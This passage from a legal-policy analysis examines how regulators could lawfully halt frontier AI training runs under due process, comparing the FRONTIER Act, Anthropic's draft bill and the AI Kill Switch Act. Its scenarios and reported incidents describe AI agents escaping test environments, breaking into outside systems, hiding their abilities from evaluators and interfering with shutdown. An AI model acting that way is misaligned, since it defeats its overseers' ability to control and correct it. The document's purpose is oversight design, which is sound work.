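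**The developer's own risk threshold** is useful evidence because the company set it and knows the model best. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. But the company can rewrite its thresholds, and its leaders can reject its internal safety group's recommendations. Crossing a threshold also does not prove that anyone is in danger if the required safeguards are working. The regulator should look for both a crossed threshold and a missing safeguard. Halting every run that crosses a threshold would give developers a reason to set their thresholds higher or test less often.

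On its own, none of this evidence is as good as an indictment. The best combination is probably a log from the developer's systems that an outside evaluator has read and confirmed, because both the log and the evaluator come from outside the regulator.

### A model outside its test environment tonight

At 10 p.m. a monitor flags an agent in a training run that should be offline. Network records confirm that the agent has been exchanging data with an outside server for twenty minutes. An on-site evaluator reads the records and agrees. The automatic shutdown has failed, and the engineers do not know how the agent got out. The regulator calls the developer, which wants to keep the run going while it investigates. At 10:40 p.m. the regulator orders the run paused.

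A twelve-hour pause costs the developer $2.4 million on the earlier assumptions, and the checkpoint preserves nearly all of its work. The risk of a mistake is low, because two kinds of record agree and someone outside the agency has checked them. The government has a strong interest in acting that night, because the agent could attack another system or copy data at any moment. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their controls during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September escape lasted less than three hours in total, so a hearing on even one day's notice would have come too late.

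An official at 10.40 has to judge the danger on what is known then, even though the developer could later argue that the September agent only asked a chatbot some questions. The right to a prior hearing does not depend on whether the official turns out to be correct, as the Albuquerque restaurant owner learned.

The amount of data sent out can rule out some harms. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes. If only three megabytes were sent out, nobody has received a full copy, which would rule out the worst kind of theft. But three megabytes is more than enough for an agent to send instructions to a computer it is attacking.

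*Good* raises a better objection, that a less restrictive measure might be enough. If the developer stops the run itself and promises in writing not to restart it until someone has verified the repair, the regulator has little need for an order that night. The regulator should ask for that promise in the first telephone call. An order becomes necessary if the developer refuses, or if it can't make the shutdown work and needs the data centre's owner to cut the power.

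By morning the developer may say it has closed the gap and wants to resume. The regulator could reasonably keep the run paused for a day or two while an evaluator tests the repair. OpenAI needed until 1 October to satisfy itself, so the developer cannot assume that a quick patch ends the danger. But once the model has stopped running, the regulator has time to hear the developer's engineers and can no longer cite the 10 p.m. emergency as a reason for refusing to hear them.

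The regulator could also extend the order to other runs that depend on the same faulty filter. It would need separate evidence to halt a run in another data centre with a different network.

### A dangerous ability three weeks away

An evaluator tests each week's checkpoint for the ability to attack well-protected computer systems. The score has risen by ten points a week and is now 60. The regulator considers 90 dangerous, and at this rate the model will reach that score in three weeks. The model has not escaped or broken any rule.

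Stopping the run today and holding a hearing in a week would cost the developer $33.6 million in idle chips. The developer might also argue convincingly that progress is slowing, that the model has memorised some of the test, or that safeguards now in preparation will be ready in time. These are disagreements about a prediction, so the developer's reply is far more likely to correct a mistake than in a dispute about whether a connection took place.

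The regulator would lose very little by listening first. It could send its evidence today, receive a written reply on day five and decide on day seven. Even if the score began to rise twice as fast, the model would not reach 90 for another ten and a half days. A court would probably find that these facts did not justify an order without notice, although they might well justify one after the hearing.

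OpenAI's work on its Astra model shows how those extra days can be used. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have a Critical level of hacking ability. It gathered more evidence and, 25 days later, on 1 September, announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Meanwhile it allowed some Astra training to continue under its strictest security rules and kept many other jobs paused. A hearing could produce a similar compromise, which a regulator acting alone on the first day might not think of.

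The regulator could borrow the coal-mine law's test, which compares how soon the danger will arrive with how long it takes to correct. If the safeguards will take five weeks to build and the ability will arrive in three, the danger looks imminent. But pausing the run also corrects the problem, and it takes minutes, so the regulator can wait as long as it leaves enough time to decide and then stop the run before the model reaches 90.

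A sudden jump in the score to 85 would justify halting the run before a hearing, as would evidence that the model was hiding its ability. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave, so a score of 60 may understate what a model can do. The regulator could reduce some of this uncertainty by asking the developer to test daily and to pause voluntarily at 75 until the hearing ends. If the developer refused, the regulator would have a much stronger reason to act at once.

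### Pausing, disconnecting or deleting

The result of the Mathews test also depends on what the order requires. Pausing at a checkpoint is usually the easiest halt to defend, because the developer can resume from almost the same place. If a model is misbehaving, the order should stop its output and its access to tools before allowing the save. Otherwise, the model would remain active while the computers wrote a very large file.

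**Cutting network access** is less restrictive still, because the run may be able to continue with stored data. A developer would argue under *Good* that the regulator must try this first. That argument is strong when the only problem is an unnecessary connection that someone can physically unplug, but weaker when the model has already gotten past a software barrier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among its own testing agents' findings. A regulator would have good reason to doubt that another hastily installed software filter would hold overnight.

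Disconnecting a model doesn't stop it from becoming more capable, so it would not fully address the forecast risk. It could still make waiting for a hearing safer by reducing what the model could do in the meantime.

Deleting the weights is different because no later hearing can bring them back. On the sixtieth day of the run, deletion would destroy $288 million of computing, plus whatever the trained model was worth. It would also destroy evidence the developer might need to prove the regulator wrong, which is the same complaint the Chicago poultry company made about its barrels. Weights in secure storage do nothing unless someone runs them, so the government gains almost nothing by deleting them before a hearing. If it fears theft, it can order the developer to encrypt the files and divide the key between two people.

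Urgent deletion might be reasonable in one situation, when the agent has placed a copy of itself on someone else's server. Erasing that copy does little harm to the developer, which still has the original. Even then, the regulator should first preserve a sealed copy as evidence.

### What to record in the first hour

An inspector has to write things down quickly, both because computers may overwrite their logs and because a court will judge the order by the reasons the regulator had when it acted. For an order like the one at 10.40 p.m., the record should cover:

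- **The run.** Its name, the checkpoint in use, a digital fingerprint of that file, and the time of the last save.
- **The timeline.** When the event began, when the monitor raised the alert, who acknowledged it, and when each attempt to stop the run succeeded or failed.
- **What the model did.** The original commands and network records, including the destination, how much data went each way, and whether the outside server replied.
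- **What it should have been able to do.** Its instructions and permissions, and the particular barrier that failed.
- **What it could still reach.** Any open connections, passwords or tools, and other runs that depend on the same barrier.
- **The developer's explanation.** Who spoke for the company, what they disputed, and whether they offered to stop.
- **Narrower measures.** Whether anyone tried disconnecting the model or removing a tool, and why that was not enough.
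- **The likely cost.** How many chips the order will leave idle and how many the developer can use for something else.
- **The witnesses.** Who saw the evidence first-hand, and any personal or financial ties they have to the developer or its rivals.
- **What nobody knows yet.** If the engineers have not found the escape route, the inspector should write that down plainly, with the name of the person looking for it and the time of the next update.

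## What procedure should an AI stop-order law contain?

An AI stop-order law should let an agency halt a training run at once and let a judge examine the facts within days. The most detailed proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce act at once and would guarantee the developer a hearing inside the department. Its main weakness is that no court could review the facts behind the Secretary's first order unless a second order followed, which might not happen until day 45.

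Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a judge before it could block a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act alone, but only after something had gone wrong.

None of these is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then. Three senators are negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

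### What the Secretary must find

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Because it names development, a developer could hardly argue that Congress never authorised orders to halt training. The Secretary can choose to restrict just part of the work, or just work that lacks a specified safeguard, which makes it easier to use the less restrictive measure favoured in *Good*.

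The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following in that incident:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
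- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

"Material" suits this subject better than the bank regulators' "likely", since a one in a hundred chance of mass deaths is surely material.

The bill's harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill, complains that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. In the earlier example, an agent escapes its test environment at 10 p.m. The bill makes loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. To halt the run, however, the Secretary would have to explain how the agent might cause a billion dollars of damage before anyone knows what it is doing. A better statute would treat a confirmed escape as sufficient grounds for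 a short halt.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under that wording, the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be far off. A six-month training run that may produce a dangerous model in month five arguably presents a risk on the first day. Congress could adapt the timing test from the coal-mine law in *Hodel* and allow a summary order only if the harm might occur, or become unavoidable, before a hearing could finish. Without such a limit, a Secretary might follow the statute and still issue an unconstitutional order.

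The bill may not cover unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run takes about 11.6 days to pass that figure. Until then, a developer could argue that there is no frontier model to halt. The definition also requires a model to be available or in use in commerce, and an unfinished one may be neither.

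The Secretary would answer that the bill covers companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and that a power over development should include training. That is probably the better reading, but Congress could avoid the argument by adding the words "including a model still in training".

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might have stopped the June 2026 export letter if the real concern was a cyberweapon. But the letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could try citing it too.

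### Notice unless there is no time

The first emergency order is provisional, and the Secretary can issue it on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding or preparing a technical assessment. The order must still identify the model, describe the dangerous circumstances "with reasonable particularity" and give its preliminary basis. It must also set a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. The wind-farm letters of 2025 would not have met several of these requirements.

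Before issuing the order, the Secretary must give the developer notice, an opportunity to fix the problem and an opportunity to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps by determining that the imminence of the risk "forecloses" them, but must put the reasons in writing and serve them with the order. This exception is narrower than those in the nuclear regulations and the APA, which let an agency skip notice for wilful conduct even when there is plenty of time. It fits the requirement in *Fuentes* of a special need for prompt action. Written reasons would also help the Secretary's lawyers defend the order under *Chenery*.

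The bill sensibly sets no minimum length for the notice, so a half-hour telephone call might be enough at night. But the exception does not clearly cover a developer who would use the warning to copy its weights abroad, because the problem in that case is the warning itself. Congress could add a second exception for that case and, as the court did in *Hesai*, require evidence about the particular developer.

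After issuing an order without notice, the Secretary must "promptly" give the developer an opportunity to fix the problem. The bill does not repeat the words "to be heard" here, so the developer's first guaranteed chance to argue its case is the expedited hearing.

### From day 0 to day 135

This timeline assumes that the developer applies for a hearing on the last permitted day and that the Secretary uses all the available time.

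| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 55 | If the developer sued on day 45, the court must have set a schedule |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

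A developer should apply much sooner than day 10. The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the Secretary's decision, whichever comes first. Applying on day 1 moves the decision deadline up to day 31, so the order must end or be replaced by a final order by day 38. If idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, as in the earlier example, lifting the order on day 38 instead of day 45 saves $33.6 million.

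A faster route is for the developer to ask the Secretary to rescind the order. The Secretary must answer within 14 days and must lift the order if its conditions are met or the risk has passed. But the developer has no right to a hearing or to see the evidence on such a request, and the Secretary can summarily refuse a second request that raises nothing new. This route is therefore best for a developer that has already repaired the fault and can prove it.

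The lapse rule gives the Secretary a good reason to meet the deadlines. When a developer has applied for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding that application and while the provisional order is still in force. If day 45 passes without a decision, the halt ends, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same work unless the facts are materially different. The New York racing law at issue in *Barchi* had no comparable rule.

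A decision by day 40 is also well within the 90 days allowed in *Mallen*. The timetable would probably satisfy due process in a case with strong evidence from outside the department. Meeting it requires staff who can read training logs and prepare a hearing quickly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would need those staff.

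A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it any number of times. Each renewal needs a new written finding based on current facts, but the bill provides no new hearing. One provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a run stopped for 405 days. Congress should require a new hearing at each renewal, because evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards may be out of date after three months.

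### An order no court may review

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes review in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit, but does not mention when that review may begin. Under section 8(k), a provisional order is not final agency action, and no court may "review, enjoin, set aside, suspend, limit, or stay" it before the Secretary issues a final order. The only exception is for certain constitutional claims.

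Suppose the Secretary halts a run because a checkpoint failed a biological weapons test, and the developer discovers that the department tested the wrong file. The developer applies for a hearing on day 1. On day 30 the Secretary rescinds the order, so the developer never has a final order to challenge. Idle chips have cost the developer $144 million, and no judge may decide whether the original order had any basis. If the Secretary instead let the order lapse on day 45, the loss would be $216 million.

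A provisional order might never become public, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders and rescissions but not provisional orders that lapse. Congressional committees would receive a copy of the order within three days and might question it, but they could not suspend it.

The reasoning that let the D.C. Circuit decide *Sholly* after the venting was over would not help the developer here, because it cannot give a court jurisdiction that Congress has withheld.

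Unreviewable orders also give officials bargaining power. Under section 8, a Secretary could offer early rescission in return for commitments like those Anthropic made in June 2026, knowing that the company could not ask a judge to review the evidence. The bill says rescission may depend only on the risk, but a company losing millions of dollars a day might agree to other terms anyway.

### Does the exception for constitutional claims help?

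The exception, in section 8(k)(7), preserves claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary", violates the Constitution. It plainly lets a developer argue that the whole procedure is invalid, or that the Secretary cannot constitutionally hold the power. It is harder to tell whether the exception covers a developer who accepts the procedure but argues that the Secretary used it unconstitutionally in one order.

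The developer's lawyer would argue that such a claim is still about "this section", as the Secretary has applied it. The wording is also not clear enough, under *Webster v. Doe*, to keep constitutional claims out of court. If a judge agreed, the ban on injunctions would not apply, and the judge could suspend the order within days. The developer might even be able to sue in California, because the exception overrides the rest of subsection (k), including the rule that sends these cases to Washington.

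The government's lawyer would reply that the drafters used "emergency order" throughout section 8 but left it out of the exception. They preserved challenges to the law, and nothing suggests they meant to include challenges to each use of it. If the exception covered those too, almost any developer could call its complaint a due process claim and escape the ban. In *MCorp*, the Supreme Court strictly enforced a similar ban for bank regulators.

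The developer probably has the stronger argument. On the government's reading, if a Secretary halted a run to punish a company for criticising the administration, no court could hear the free speech claim for up to 45 days. If the order then lapsed, a court might never hear it. Judges usually avoid readings like that when the wording allows another.

But winning this argument would not help the developer whose model the department had confused with another, because a factual mistake does not by itself violate due process. The developer would have to claim instead that the Constitution required earlier access to a judge. *Mallen* weighs against that claim. The developer could answer that no grand jury had examined its case, and that Judge Kaplan relied on the Manhattan restaurant owners' immediate access to a state court.

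A court might well uphold section 8 in general but find it inadequate as applied to a developer halted for weeks on the department's unsupported claims. The exception therefore makes the statute more likely to survive a challenge but does little to correct ordinary errors. Congress could fix this by letting the Washington court suspend a provisional order that lacks adequate evidence and requiring it to rule within five days of the developer's filing. Banks already have ten days to challenge a temporary order in court.

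### Even a final order may be hard to suspend

Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in Washington. The court must expedite the case and set a schedule within ten days, but it has no deadline for ruling.

The bill allows the court to "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, that rules out the usual early relief, for which a company must show only that it will probably win. But another paragraph provides that a lawsuit does not suspend the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", which suggests that the judge has some power to act early. Congress should decide whether the judge has that power, because a developer whose training run has three weeks left gains little from a judgment in three months.

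### Who proves what at the hearing

The hearing provisions are the best part of section 8. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order", a phrase also found in the nuclear regulations. The bill's definitions do not cover it. Congress should adopt the NRC's definition and specify that a dangerous condition is enough to support an order, even without a violation.

The Secretary must also give the developer any technical assessment and "all information on which the Secretary relied". This goes further than *Ralls*, because section 8 makes no exception for secrets at the hearing. The Secretary would apparently have to disclose a classified pathogen test or not rely on it. Officials would resist disclosing the test, but without it they might have to end a justified halt. A workable rule would use the security clearances and unclassified summaries discussed in *Al Haramain*.

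The disclosure duty also may not cover evidence that favors the developer. If the department ran five tests and relied on the only alarming one, the other four might not count as information on which the Secretary relied. Those results could matter more to the developer than anything in the order, so the bill should require the Secretary to disclose them.

The Secretary also decides the outcome, although an officer the Secretary chooses may conduct the hearing. The bill does not expressly end the order at once if the developer wins. As written, the order lapses seven days after the decision whichever side wins, and the Secretary could issue a final order in the meantime by making a new written finding. Other provisions suggest that an unsupported order should be lifted immediately, but the bill should say so expressly. Giving the decision to another agency, as Congress did for pilots, would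 be better still.

Independent evidence could partly make up for this. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A verifier's referral could provide some of the assurance that the indictment provided in *Mallen*. Seventy-two hours is too long to wait if an agent has escaped, so the bill should require verifiers to call the Secretary immediately and send the written report later.

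### Penalties for continuing to train

A developer that disobeyed an order would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Under the earlier assumptions, a day's halt could cost $14.8 million in idle chips and delayed earnings, so a company might lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. The threat of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation would probably deter its executives more than the fine.

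The order also binds anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it, which would include the owner of a data centre the developer rents. The Attorney General would sue for the fine in the Washington court, which avoids most of the argument about whether an agency can impose fines itself after *Jarkesy*. The judge must order compliance once the government shows that someone has disobeyed the order or is about to. The government could therefore be in court on the first night, even though the developer could not challenge the facts there.

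In an enforcement case, nobody may reopen the validity of a final order. That is defensible because the developer had a chance to sue earlier, as the beef seller did in *Yakus*. The rule does not mention provisional orders, but the ban on reviewing them still applies. Read literally, the ban would let a prosecutor seek prison for disobeying a provisional order that had since lapsed, and no court could review whether the order had been justified.

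A court would probably not let prosecutors convict a developer of defying a stop order if the developer never had a chance to contest the order in court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors rely on deportation orders to prove a crime when the defendants had been effectively denied any court review of those orders. Congress could avoid the problem by letting a defendant contest any order that no court was able to review earlier. The developer would still have to stop when ordered, because relying on that defence and losing could mean prison.

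### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic circulated a very different draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These figures are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. "Release or use" might not cover training, unless running a model during training counts as use.

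Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before blocking anything. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If he is right, the government would have a harder task than under the ordinary injunction test, in which a judge weighs the harm on both sides.

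Ordinary temporary restraining orders show that going to court first can be fairly quick. Under Rule 65, a federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before that side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also describe any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require it. The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for good cause, for up to the same period, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. That party can also ask the court to lift the order after giving the applicant two days' notice.

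Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the company's proposal with the way courts deal with urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that frontier AI mistakes can be impossible to undo, so the halt must come first and the argument later. He added that even the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a restraining order without notice. (That law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, limits such an order to five days.)

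The delay from seeking a judge's approval matters only in some cases. Suppose the regulator is ready to halt an escaped agent at 10.40 p.m. If lawyers need two hours to prepare sworn statements and a duty judge needs one hour to read them, the order arrives at 1.40 a.m., when an escape as short as OpenAI's in September would already be over. If an AI system is still three weeks from developing a dangerous ability, a day's delay for a court hearing does no harm.

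Going to court first is slower, but it makes a stop order more likely to survive a challenge. A developer would have little basis to complain that nobody independent checked the evidence, and judicial supervision counted in favour of the procedure upheld in *Mitchell v. W.T. Grant*. Going to court first also comes closest to the *Freedman* safeguards if a halt turns out to restrain speech. But a judge's approval does not excuse unnecessary secrecy, as *Good* showed. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a ten-day restraining order against a white supremacist group's rallies because officials had made no effort to notify the group before going to the judge.

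Anthropic's draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If the judge were unavailable or unpersuaded, there might be no lawful way to stop a dangerous model that night. Cimino says the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place, which is hard to reconcile with a complete bar. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and says it is willing to keep discussing how to block models. The bill is still a discussion draft, and no member of Congress is reported to have introduced it.

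### A kill switch at Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Lieu's office. Their bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

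The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts four kinds of event outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, such as a system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend

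Three of these require no injury. An agent that evaded its monitor would probably qualify, and no one would need to estimate a billion-dollar loss. The Secretary would be acting on a past event that officials can confirm from logs, which is stronger evidence than a forecast. But the Secretary could not act on a forecast, even if tests showed that a model would be able to design a pathogen the next day.

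The bill is also poorly suited to stopping training. It lists stopping a system's output, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but these actions might not stop training on stored text. The bill also covers only companies that make the technology available to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a new model that nobody outside the company can use may fall outside the bill. Homeland Security could update the definitions by rule, but a court might not let it broaden them enough to cover these cases.

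The bill would give a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a stop order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have to decide within five days, but silence would count as a refusal. The bill provides no prior notice, no hearing on the order, no right to see the evidence and no expiry date. A Secretary could therefore halt a system indefinitely without answering the company's objections.

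The company could at least go straight to the D.C. Circuit within the first 60 days. That is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, but appeals courts normally rely on written records and do not hear witnesses. If the dispute were about whether an engineer had switched off a monitor, the judges would probably have to send the case back for someone else to hear the testimony. The company might also demand a jury under *Jarkesy*, because the Secretary would impose the fines, up to $20 million a day, after an agency hearing.

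This design is probably the fastest of the three for responding to an incident that has already happened, but its orders would be the most vulnerable to a due process challenge after the first few days.

### Combining the designs

Congress could combine the agency's speed with the court's independence by letting the agency issue an order that takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the agency files its evidence in court. A judge would then have five days to decide whether adequate evidence supported keeping the order in force until the full hearing. A developer stopped by mistake would get a ruling by day 8. On the earlier assumptions, idle chips would have cost it $38.4 million by then, compared with $216 million by day 45. The agency would need lawyers and engineers ready to prepare a case within three days, and judges would need technical help, but these would cost little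 compared with wrongly stopping a run for six weeks.

| Design choice | Precedent | Legal risk it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Name training expressly in the statute | *West Virginia v. EPA* | A court finds that Congress never granted the power |
| Ask whether harm could occur before a hearing can finish | *Hodel* | The agency skips a hearing it had time to hold |
| Require notice unless written, case-specific reasons rule it out | *Fuentes*, *Hesai* | A due process claim over missing notice |
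| Make the agency prove adequate evidence and disclose its file | NRC orders, *Ralls* | A mistaken order survives because the developer cannot answer it |
| Send the order to a judge within days | *Freedman*, temporary bank orders | The order lapses without any review of the facts |
| Set an end date and require new findings and a hearing to renew | *Barchi*, restraining orders | A temporary halt becomes permanent |
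| Collect fines in court and allow a defence if no earlier review was available | *Jarkesy*, *Mendoza-Lopez* | A jury claim, or punishment under an order no court has examined |
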